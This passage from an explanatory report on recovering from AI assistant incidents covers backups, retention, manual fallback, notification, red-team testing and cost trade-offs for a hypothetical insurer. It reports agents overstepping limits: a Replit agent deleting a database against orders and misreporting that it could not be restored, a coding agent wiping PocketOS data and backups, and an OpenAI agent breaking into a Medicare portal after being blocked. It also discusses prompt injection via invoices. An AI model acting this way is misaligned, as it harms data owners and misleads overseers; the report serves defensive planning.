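These items also depend on one another. If the insurer restores last year's instructions but the supplier now runs a newer model, the assistant will run on a combination that nobody has tested. Saving the model version, instructions and tool settings together as one dated set helps avoid this.

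### Backups that fail along with the original

Copies of data can all be lost at once, as happened at the Danish shipping company Maersk in June 2017. NotPetya, malicious software that spread through an update to a Ukrainian tax program, wiped computers across Maersk's network. The company had backups of most individual servers, but for its domain controllers, the servers that record who may log in, it relied on about 150 machines that continually copied data to one another. According to Andy Greenberg's reporting for *Wired*, NotPetya wiped all but one, in Ghana, which a power cut had disconnected. Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, later said that staff reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. The company put the cost at up to $300 million.

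AI agents have since caused similar accidents on a smaller scale. In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, even though he had told it to change nothing. The agent then wrote that the data was impossible to restore, but Replit's restore function worked when Lemkin tried it. Staff should therefore check an agent's account of what it has destroyed.

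PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by its founder, Jer Crane, describes how a coding agent deleted the company's production database and backups on 24 April 2026 with a single command to its hosting company, Railway. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* reports that the agent was trying to fix mismatched credentials and used an access key it had found. Nobody at PocketOS had realised how much access that key gave. The Verge advises some caution about the details because part of the account comes from the chatbot itself.

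Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that Railway did not ask for confirmation and kept the backups on the same storage volume as the live data. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours. PocketOS eventually got its data back. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) credits Railway's chief executive, who stepped in after Crane's account had spread widely online, but few companies can rely on such help in a recovery plan.

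Maersk and PocketOS both suffered a common-cause failure, in which several protections fail at once because they depend on the same thing. At Maersk the controllers shared a network, and at PocketOS the data and backups shared a volume and a key. The insurer can look for this weakness by checking whether any single login, supplier or command could destroy its data and every copy. It should keep at least one copy with a different provider, under a different administrator, where none of the assistant's credentials work.

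Backups can also fail on their own. When an engineer at the software company GitLab deleted the wrong database in January 2017, the company discovered that none of its five backup and copying methods was working reliably. It recovered most of the data from a copy that someone happened to have made six hours earlier. A backup program's report that it has finished is therefore weak evidence that the backup works, so the insurer needs to restore a copy now and then to check.

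### An index that someone altered 67 days ago

Suppose an unknown person changes 40 passages in the insurer's search index. The assistant now tells handlers that policyholders must pay the first £1,000 of any damage from a burst pipe, when the true figure is £250. Each affected claimant receives £750 too little. A handler notices the error after 67 days.

The insurer copies its index every night and keeps the copies for 30 days. The oldest copy dates from 37 days after the alteration, so all 30 contain the false figure. The insurer therefore has no clean copy, even though it met its recovery point objective every night.

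The insurer could have avoided this by keeping copies for longer. If each copy takes up 50 gigabytes, 30 nightly copies need 1.5 terabytes of storage and 90 need 4.5. Keeping 30 nightly copies and 12 monthly ones needs only 2.1 terabytes and reaches back a year. However, the newest clean monthly copy might date from a month before the alteration, which would make it about 98 days old. The insurer would then have to add more than three months of claims to it.

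Staff also have to work out which copies are clean. With 90 nightly copies, they can check the middle one for the false figure, then the middle of whichever half contains the change from clean to altered, and so on. This finds the last clean copy in at most seven checks, but it works only if staff know what the alteration looks like and it stayed in place once made.

Keeping backups longer conflicts with deleting claims, because old backups still contain claims that the insurer has deleted from its live systems. The insurer can keep a list of deleted file numbers and delete those files again after any restoration.

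Some storage services offer copies that nobody can change or erase before a set date, even with an administrator's password. These copies would have protected PocketOS, provided the agent could not delete the whole account. They would not have helped the insurer with the altered index, because they also preserve any errors made before the data was copied, and all 30 copies would have contained the wrong figure.

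The insurer can also recover without old copies of the index by rebuilding it from the source documents. At ten files a second, processing the 200,000 claim files takes about five and a half hours, and the policy documents add a little more time. This works if the documents are correct. If someone changed those too, the insurer needs a log of each change, with its author, date and previous wording, so that staff can reverse the changes they cannot explain. The log must go back at least 67 days, and the person who altered the documents must not have been able to edit it.

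| Method | Does it work here? | Age of the restored index | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly copies for 90 days | Yes | About 68 days | Someone discovers the change within 90 days |
| Nightly copies for 30 days, monthly for a year | Yes | Up to about 98 days | Someone discovers the change within about a year |
| Unalterable copies for 30 days | No | No clean copy | Someone discovers the change within 30 days |
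| Rebuilding from documents and a change log | Yes | Current | The documents are right, or the log can correct them |

Rebuilding is the best choice for the index, and it doesn't require knowing how the person got in. It also helps the investigation, because a program can compare the rebuilt index with the altered one and list the 40 passages that differ.

The insurer can then search the assistant's log for answers that used those passages. If handlers ask 2,000 questions a day, the assistant has given about 96,000 answers in the roughly 48 working days since the alteration. If 300 of them used a false passage, staff only have to review those. But if the insurer deletes its logs after 60 days, it will never find the affected answers from the first week after the alteration.

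Many claim files, however, are originals that the insurer cannot rebuild from other records, so they need both long retention and unalterable storage.

### When the supplier's model changes or disappears

The insurer cannot keep a copy of a model it rents. If the supplier replaces the model and the assistant starts to misread invoices, the insurer can return to the old version only if the supplier still offers it. Some suppliers let customers stay on a named version for a time, which gives the insurer time to run its 200 test claims on the new version before switching, and to adjust its instructions if the results are worse.

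A government can also cut off access to a model at short notice. In June 2026 the White House banned Anthropic from releasing its models to people who were not US citizens, and it later told OpenAI to pause the release of more powerful models. The Spokesman-Review's *ChatGPT owner says AI acted on its own* reports that the White House afterwards lifted both restrictions. A British insurer whose staff relied on an American model would have had to find out quickly whether such a ban covered that model. If it did, the insurer would have lost access to the model, though no list of attacks on the insurer would have included this.

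A contract with a second supplier is the obvious precaution. Instructions written for one model may work worse with another, so the insurer has to test the backup model regularly on its own claims. It could instead keep a copy of a model that anyone can download and run. Nobody can withdraw a copy the insurer already has, but the insurer would need suitable computers and someone to maintain them, and it might have to accept weaker answers.

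A replacement assistant may have the same problem as the original. If a hidden instruction in an invoice caused the incident, a second model that reads the same invoice with the same tools may follow the instruction too. The insurer should start any replacement in the same restricted state as a restored assistant.

### Working without the assistant

Until the assistant returns, handlers have to do its work. Suppose it normally prepares 600 routine claims a day, and a handler needs 25 minutes to prepare one. That is 250 hours a day, enough work for 33 people. If the insurer can spare only 20, they will complete 360 claims a day and leave 240. After five days, the assistant's full recovery time objective, 1,200 claimants will be waiting.

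The plan should state which claims come first, such as those from people without heating or drivers who cannot get to work. Staff need the policy terms, telephone numbers and payment forms where they can reach them without the assistant. New handlers may never have settled a claim by hand, so they need practice while the assistant is still running.

An outage also brings new risks. Payments that handlers make by hand do not count towards the assistant's refund cap, so they need their own limit. Staff who are used to an AI tool and face a long queue may paste claims into a public chatbot. The insurer can reduce that risk by telling staff when it expects the assistant to return and which claims can wait.

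Shutting down the assistant is therefore expensive. If an hour of a handler's time costs £25, doing the assistant's work by hand costs £6,250 a day. The refund cap limits wrongful refunds to £5,000 a day, so switching off the whole assistant to prevent refund fraud could cost more than the fraud. The insurer would do better to remove only the refund tool and let the assistant continue to search and summarise. An attacker who wants to disrupt the company could also trigger false alarms to make staff shut the assistant down.

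The comparison changes if medical reports are leaving the company, because no cap limits the harm from that. The person on duty at night should not have to work this out alone, so the plan can state in advance which losses justify a full shutdown and which call only for removing a tool. The company can also promise not to blame anyone for a shutdown that turns out to be unnecessary.

### What nobody can restore

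A backup brings back what the insurer used to have. It does not take anything back from other people. After an incident, four kinds of harm may remain:

- Disclosed data. A recipient may agree to delete a medical report, but the insurer cannot be certain that no copy survives.
- Sent messages. Recalling an email seldom works once it has left the company.
- Payments. A bank can sometimes stop or recover a transfer if the insurer calls quickly, and has little chance once the thief has moved the money on.
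- Decisions that people have acted on. A family that received £750 too little for a burst pipe may have borrowed the money or left a wall damp for two months.

For these, recovery means notice, correction and compensation. Notice lets people protect themselves, for example by watching for fraudsters who know the details of their claim. The insurer should tell them what happened and what it does not yet know. Correction means reopening the affected decisions without waiting for complaints, because most of the underpaid families cannot know that £1,000 was the wrong figure. Compensation covers the £750 and may also have to cover resulting costs, such as interest on a loan.

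Rebuilding the altered index would take the insurer perhaps a day, but reviewing the 300 answers could take weeks. A recovery plan that ends when the assistant is working again leaves out that review, which is most of the work.

Under British data protection law, a company must tell the regulator about a breach of personal data within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The company may supply further details later. If the risk to the people affected is high, it must also tell them without undue delay.

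### Eighty-three days before anyone told Medicare's operator

OpenAI took much longer to report an incident in Australia, though as far as anyone has found, that incident did not involve personal data. In June 2026, an agent in an internal test was researching public spending on medicine. It broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, after the portal blocked its access to some information. Most of these dates come from documents that the government released to parliament, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) lists them in Australian time.

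| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent gets into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, after reviewing past test and training runs |
| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
| 11 September, 2:12 pm | The agency's staff find the email |
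| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability |
| 29 September | OpenAI apologises |

OpenAI sent its email 83 days after the break-in and at least 29 days after its security team recorded the incident. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports OpenAI's explanation that it was "validating and investigating the facts". Checking first has some merit because a mistaken warning wastes other people's time, but the portal remained open to anyone else who found the same weakness. In August, OpenAI could have sent a two-line notice that named the system, described what the agent seemed to have done and promised corrections.

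OpenAI sent its email to an address for tips from the public, which the agency's security staff checked once a day. The email went unread for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office did not hear of the incident until nine days after it was sent. The insurer's plan should therefore contain the telephone number of a person at each organisation it may need to warn, and somebody should check the insurer's own inbox for security reports at weekends.

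The consequences appear to have been small. OpenAI described the information as aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling the impact "relatively minor". OpenAI's review also found activity on the websites of three other public bodies, but Marles said this activity appeared to be normal use of public information.

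According to OpenAI's email, the agent had also found a way to run commands on the server without a password and had created a small test file there. The agency therefore had to consider a loss of integrity as well as confidentiality. By then almost three months had passed, and any records it kept for less time than that would already be gone.

SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) reports that OpenAI apologised for failing to respond properly to the incident. At a parliamentary hearing a week later, the company accepted that its first responses "fell short" (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, 2026).

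### Restoring the weakness along with the data

A clean copy from before the compromise usually still contains the weakness that allowed it. If the insurer restores its index without finding out how someone altered it, the same person can alter it again right away. This is the strongest reason to keep investigating after the service is back, and it is why Bartock and colleagues want recovery to wait for the investigators.

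Sometimes the owner can abandon the weak part instead of repairing it. The Medicare portal was old, and the minister responsible asked for its data to be moved to the government's newer, better-protected platform. Such a move removes the known weakness and any undiscovered ones in the old portal, though the new platform will have its own.

The insurer will often have to restore service before it knows the cause, since claimants cannot wait for months. It might rebuild the index on a new server with new credentials and allow only one program to write to it, so that the attacker would need different access. It could also compare the index with the source documents every night, so that a repeated alteration would last about a day instead of 67. These measures don't require knowing who the attacker was or how they got in, but an insider who legitimately controls the new server could defeat them.

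Reliable recovery might also make a company careless about prevention. A manager who knows that the insurer can rebuild its index in an afternoon has less reason to restrict who can change it. That may be sensible for the index, but it would be a mistake to relax the rules on medical reports because "we have backups", since restoring a backup does not make a leaked report private again. The insurer can rely on recovery for things it can rebuild or replace, but it needs stricter limits on anything that could cause harm it cannot undo.

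## How to tell whether such controls work and what to spend on them

The insurer's directors can reasonably ask for evidence that refund caps, decoys and extra backups work before paying for them. The security team can test a prompt filter by counting how many of 1,000 known malicious prompts it blocks. The team cannot test protection against unknown threats this way because it has no examples of them.

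### Why the claim looks untestable

A sceptic would say that a claim to protect against unnamed threats is empty. Nobody can run an attack that nobody has thought of, so no test could prove the claim false. The sceptic could add that every control is based on some assumption about the threat. The refund cap, for instance, is based on the assumption that a thief would take money through refunds.

Engineers who favour resilience accept much of this. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, has a method for scoring how resilient a system is. In *Cyber Resiliency Metrics, Measures of Effectiveness, and Scoring*, Bodeau, Graubart and colleagues (2018) call a threat model "an essential input" to such an assessment. Experts judge how well the system can do what its owners care about under stated assumptions about its surroundings and attackers, and the score applies only under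 those assumptions.

An earlier MITRE paper, *Cyber Resilience Metrics* (Bodeau and Graubart, 2016), describes the results of such measurements as "highly sensitive" to the disruptions that the evaluator considers. It quotes other researchers' warning that even a random choice of scenario can lead to vastly different conclusions. A supplier could therefore choose a scenario that makes its product look good.

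In an appendix to NIST's handbook on cyber-resilient systems, Ross and colleagues, including Bodeau and Graubart, analyse how the handbook's techniques could counter attackers' tactics and procedures. The analysis helps a designer choose among the techniques, but it covers known methods of attack, so designers can learn little from it about unknown ones.

### Claims about losses

The insurer can answer the sceptic without promising protection against unknown threats. It can make the smaller claim that the assistant will pay out no more than £15,000 in wrongful refunds, because the cap covers every refund, no single employee can raise it, and staff will stop any misuse within three days.

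A tester can try to disprove this claim without inventing an attack, for example by trying to raise the cap with one administrator's login. If she succeeds, the claim is false, even if a real thief is unlikely to do the same.

Bodeau and Graubart take a similar approach. They assume that compromises will happen, so their measures focus on the consequences. In a later chapter, *Systems Engineering Approaches* (2019), they adopt a NIST definition of protection that goes beyond prevention to controlling whatever would "constitute asset loss".

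Bodeau and Graubart cite a measure called k-zero day safety, which counts unknown flaws without describing them. It is the number of different undiscovered flaws that an attacker would need to reach a particular asset. The number is one if a single flaw in the search service would expose the claim files, and two if the attacker would also need a flaw in separate software that checks permissions. The measure depends on an accurate map of the network, and it does not help against a claims handler who can already open the files.

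Nobody can prove that staff will notice a patient thief within three days, or that two approvers will never collude, so the insurer should record these parts of its claim as unproven assumptions. It also can't rely only on performance measures, such as how quickly it settles insurance claims. Bodeau and Graubart point out that an intruder may keep a system running well, or even improve it, to hide the theft of data.

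The sceptic is therefore right about the broad claim, and the insurer should not make it. The narrower claim covers only one kind of loss, so the insurer needs a second for medical reports and a third for the time it takes to settle insurance claims.

### Layers that fail together

Designers often combine several controls, hoping that one will work when another fails. Suppose three controls protect the claim files and each fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

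Now suppose all three rely on the same login system, and a problem with it disables them all in 5% of cases. In the other 95%, they fail independently as before. The chance that all three fail is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1%, roughly 51 times higher.

This is a common-cause failure, like the loss of Maersk's login servers. The insurer would gain far more by separating its existing controls than by buying another. A fourth control on the same login system would reduce the figure only to about 5.0%, while moving one of the existing three to a separate login system would reduce it to 0.1 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01), or about 0.6%.

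These figures are invented and cover only chance failures of the login system. An attacker who learns that one login disables three controls will target that login. AI systems probably have several such dependencies.

| Shared dependency | What could fail together at the insurer | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Identity provider (the service that checks logins) | File permissions, refund approvals and access to backups | Disable it in a test copy and see which controls still work |
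| Model supplier | The assistant and any monitor that uses the same model | Give both the same hidden instructions |
| Administrator | The refund cap, the assistant's permissions and the log gateway | List everything that one login can change |
| Log store | Anomaly detection and the search for answers based on false data | Stop the test log for an hour and see whether anyone notices |

Fail-safe defaults help with some of these. If the identity provider breaks down and the payment service refuses every refund, the insurer loses time but no money. These defaults do not help when a thief logs in with a stolen administrator's password, because the login system appears to be working normally.

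Separate products may not fail independently either. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of the same program without working together, and ran them on a million test inputs. On 1,255 of those inputs, at least two versions failed, far more than if the failures had been independent. Two language models might likewise follow the same hidden instruction, even if they come from different suppliers.

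Some risk models ignore these links. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report that some models based on FAIR, a method for estimating cyber losses, treat their variables as independent or only weakly related. They see more promise in Bayesian networks, which show how the probability of one event depends on others. The insurer could use one to represent its shared login system, but someone would still have to estimate the 5%. Jackson and colleagues note that experts struggle to give well-calibrated figures.

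### Five tests that do not depend on naming the attack

The insurer can find out what a control contributes by removing it from a copy of its system. It might fill the copy with invented claims and pretend money, plant hidden instructions in the invoices, and measure the losses with and without the prompt filter. If refunds still stop at £5,000 when the filter is off, the cap does not depend on the filter.

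The test of the SPA agent described earlier compared results with and without a control in this way, so it measured both the protection the control gave and the tasks it kept the agent from finishing. None of the 949 attacks succeeded with the control on, but by a common statistical rule of thumb, the true success rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ 949, or about 0.3%. That limit applies only to attacks like the ones in the test.

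An exercise can test whether staff can contain a loss before they know its cause. For example, the organiser tells staff that three garages have received strangers' medical reports, but doesn't say why. She times how long they take to stop more reports from going out, and notes each decision they postpone until they know the cause. If she told them at the start that the cause was a prompt injection, she would remove the hardest part of the problem.

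NIST may hold its own discussion-based exercises, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 warned that AI agent failures may develop faster than people can respond. The organiser of an exercise should therefore let the simulated harm grow while staff discuss their response. A fast response in an exercise does not prove that staff would be as fast in a real incident, but the insurer can see whether they improve from one exercise to the next.

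A red team, a group that imitates attackers, can look for weaknesses that the designers overlooked. The insurer might give the team only a goal, such as getting £1,000 paid into an account that no policy names, without describing the defences. The team is then less likely to test only the defences the designers had in mind. The insurer also needs a test by people who know all the defences, because a dishonest administrator would know them too.

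The red team needs experience with both AI and ordinary software. Components that are secure individually can be vulnerable in combination, as Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*. They compared 99 papers on AI red teams with 69 on conventional ones. None of the papers on conventional teams reported an attack on an AI component. All the papers on AI teams did, but none of those reported scanning the rest of the system or exploiting ordinary software flaws. Working testers may do more than these papers report.

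To test a detector, the insurer can treat a known type of attack as unknown. If it has examples of eight types, it can train the detector on seven, test it on the eighth, and repeat until it has left out each type once. It should pay most attention to the worst of the eight results, since a good average can hide a type that the detector misses completely.

When Abbasi and colleagues tried a simple detector on an unfamiliar collection of attacks, the results showed how large the drop can be. Somebody had already thought of even the withheld types, so the test probably overstates how well controls would work against attacks unlike any on record.

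Staff can test recovery without any attack by timing a restore from backup. They pick a past date at random, restore that date's search index to an empty server, and measure how long it takes until the assistant handles the 200 test claims correctly. They then compare that time with the recovery time objective. Regular restore tests could have revealed GitLab's unreliable backups before the company needed them.

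A few successful restores are weak evidence that backups are reliable. If one restore in four fails, the insurer still has a 32% chance (0.75<sup>4</sup>) of passing four quarterly tests in a row, but only about a 3% chance of passing 12 monthly tests.

All these tests can cause harm if the test environment is less isolated than people think, as happened at OpenAI and Anthropic. In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, voluntary advice for companies that train or evaluate highly capable agents. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is now the US government's official term for AI.) According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies recommend using AI systems as red teams only where stray actions could not harm critical systems. They also want companies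 to check that monitoring, logging, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting an agent after an incident.

### Choosing between a filter and general controls

Suppose the insurer can afford either a filter against one named attack or a set of general controls, and both cost the same. Without protection, any attack costs 10 units, where a unit is £10,000. The filter reduces the loss from the named attack to 1 but leaves the loss from every other attack at 10. The general controls reduce the loss from any attack to 4. (All these figures are invented.)

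If *p* is the probability that the next attack is the named one, the filter's expected loss is 1 × *p* + 10 × (1 − *p*), which simplifies to 10 − 9*p*. The expected loss with the general controls is always 4. The filter is better only if 10 − 9*p* is less than 4, so *p* must be greater than two-thirds. The filter's expected loss is 5.5 at a probability of 50% and 2.8 at 80%.

If the insurer cannot estimate *p*, it can compare regrets instead. Regret here means the extra loss from having made the wrong choice.

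| Choice | Loss from the named attack | Loss from another attack | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 1 | 10 | 6 |
| General controls | 4 | 4 | 3 |

If the insurer buys the filter and another attack comes, it loses 10 when it could have lost 4, a regret of 6. If it buys the general controls and the named attack comes, it loses 4 when it could have lost 1, a regret of 3. A cautious board would choose the general controls because their largest regret is smaller.

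This rule can be used without probabilities, but it ignores them even when good estimates exist. If the named attack made up 99% of attacks, the filter's expected loss would be only 1.09, yet the rule would still select the general controls. It suits cases where the insurer has no idea what will come next.

Attackers may also respond to the insurer's choice. If fraudsters discover that the filter blocks hidden instructions in invoices, some will try another route, which will lower *p*. This effect matters less for accidents, such as a supplier's faulty update, because no one is trying to get around the filter.

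### The case for buying both

The insurer may be able to use both controls. Suppose that together they cut the loss from the named attack to 1 and the loss from any other attack to 4. The expected loss is then 4 − 3*p*, or 2.5 if *p* is 50%.

In that case, adding the filter to the general controls saves 4 − 2.5 = 1.5 units per attack, or £15,000. Adding the general controls to the filter saves 5.5 − 2.5 = 3 units, or £30,000. If the insurer expects one attack every four years, it should pay up to £3,750 a year for the filter once it has the general controls, or up to £7,500 a year for the general controls once it has the filter. These limits have to cover all the controls' costs, including delayed refunds and staff time spent on false alarms.

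Buying both therefore makes sense if each costs less than the savings it adds. A filter is often cheap, so an insurer with good general controls may still want one. The calculation assumes that the two don't fail together. If one login system can disable both, the savings will be smaller.

### Where the numbers would come from

The losses are easier to estimate than the probabilities. The insurer can find out how much its refund service can pay out in a day and how much it costs to handle claims by hand. It can estimate how much a control reduces a loss by removing that control in a test copy of the system. This estimate is least reliable for the filter, because tests on known prompts are weak evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who adapts to it.

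Records of past incidents are a poor guide to *p*. They include only the attacks that somebody recognised, so the named attack's share looks larger than it is. An insurer that relies on them will tend to spend too much on the filter.

Other industries estimate the chance of a disaster by assigning probabilities to the smaller failures that could lead to it. Nuclear engineers have done this since the 1970s. Jackson and colleagues point out that the method assumes people can identify most of the ways a system can fail in advance, and that this assumption fits AI systems poorly.

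The insurer doesn't need a precise figure for *p*, though. If three advisers put it at 20%, 40% and 60%, the general controls are still the better choice because all three estimates are below two-thirds. If the estimates fall on both sides of two-thirds, the insurer can compare regrets or buy both.

A company's records can also bias its spending. Many companies keep a risk register, a list of risks with their estimated likelihood and impact. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026, draft) explains how technology risk registers feed into an enterprise's overall risk profile. An unnamed threat has no entry in the register, so it is easy to leave out of the budget. The insurer can avoid this by adding entries for losses, such as "wrongful refunds from any cause".

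### What current frameworks cover

Directors may prefer to follow a published framework instead of doing their own calculations. Some US government frameworks start from outcomes, such as working backups, while others start from named attacks.

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, published in 2024, is a voluntary list of outcomes under six headings: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies the same outcomes to AI. This preliminary draft covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. According to Goodwin Procter's *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance* (2026), the draft offers considerations instead of requirements. NIST was still reviewing comments on it in November 2026, according to the project's page, *Cyber SI Profile*.

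NIST's planned control overlays for AI are more specific. An overlay adapts NIST's general catalogue of security controls to a particular kind of system. In a January outline, NIST (2026) proposes starting from its list of attacks on AI, matching them to controls, and giving the relevant attack numbers beside each control. The outline covers predictive AI, such as software that screens job applicants. The overlay for agents, which the insurer needs most, comes last in the planned series.

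NIST had planned to release the first drafts by mid-2026 and finish the series in 2027. However, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, a project page updated on 20 October, lists only the outline and an earlier concept paper. In November, NIST (2026) also published a draft of a new version of the list of attacks, which concentrates on agents.

RAND, an American research organisation, has also produced a guide to AI security. RAND's *Appendix D. Key Sources and Recommended Reading* shows that the guide draws on both catalogues of attacks and general security standards, but not how much weight it gives each source.

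| Document | Outcomes or general controls | Named attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 | Tested backups, among many other outcomes | No particular attack, but one outcome is a record of threats |
| Megas and colleagues' AI profile | The same outcomes, applied to AI | Deepfakes and AI-assisted fraud |
| NIST's outline for an overlay | Least privilege, event logging, provenance | Attack numbers beside each control |
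| RAND's sources | ISO 27001, a standard for managing security | MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI |

The insurer can use the framework's outcomes to check that it has planned for each kind of loss, and the attack lists to choose filters and design tests. The two approaches overlap because many of the controls in NIST's outline are general. For example, least privilege limits harm from a careless employee even if NIST lists it as an answer to a particular attack. The insurer should also record which losses least privilege limits, so that nobody drops it when that attack becomes rare.

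A definition of an incident based on its outcome can still require people to know the cause. NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's rules or safeguards. This definition doesn't require anyone to name an attack, but an action does not count as uninstructed if an attacker directed it. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* therefore concludes that harm caused mainly by prompt injection falls outside the definition.

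If the insurer's assistant emails claim files to a repair firm, staff will not know at first whether a hidden instruction in an invoice caused it or the assistant malfunctioned. MeriTalk reports that NIST is considering splitting its main incident response guidance into one part for cybersecurity incidents and another for misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. A recovery plan organised by type of loss would give the insurer the same first steps under either part.
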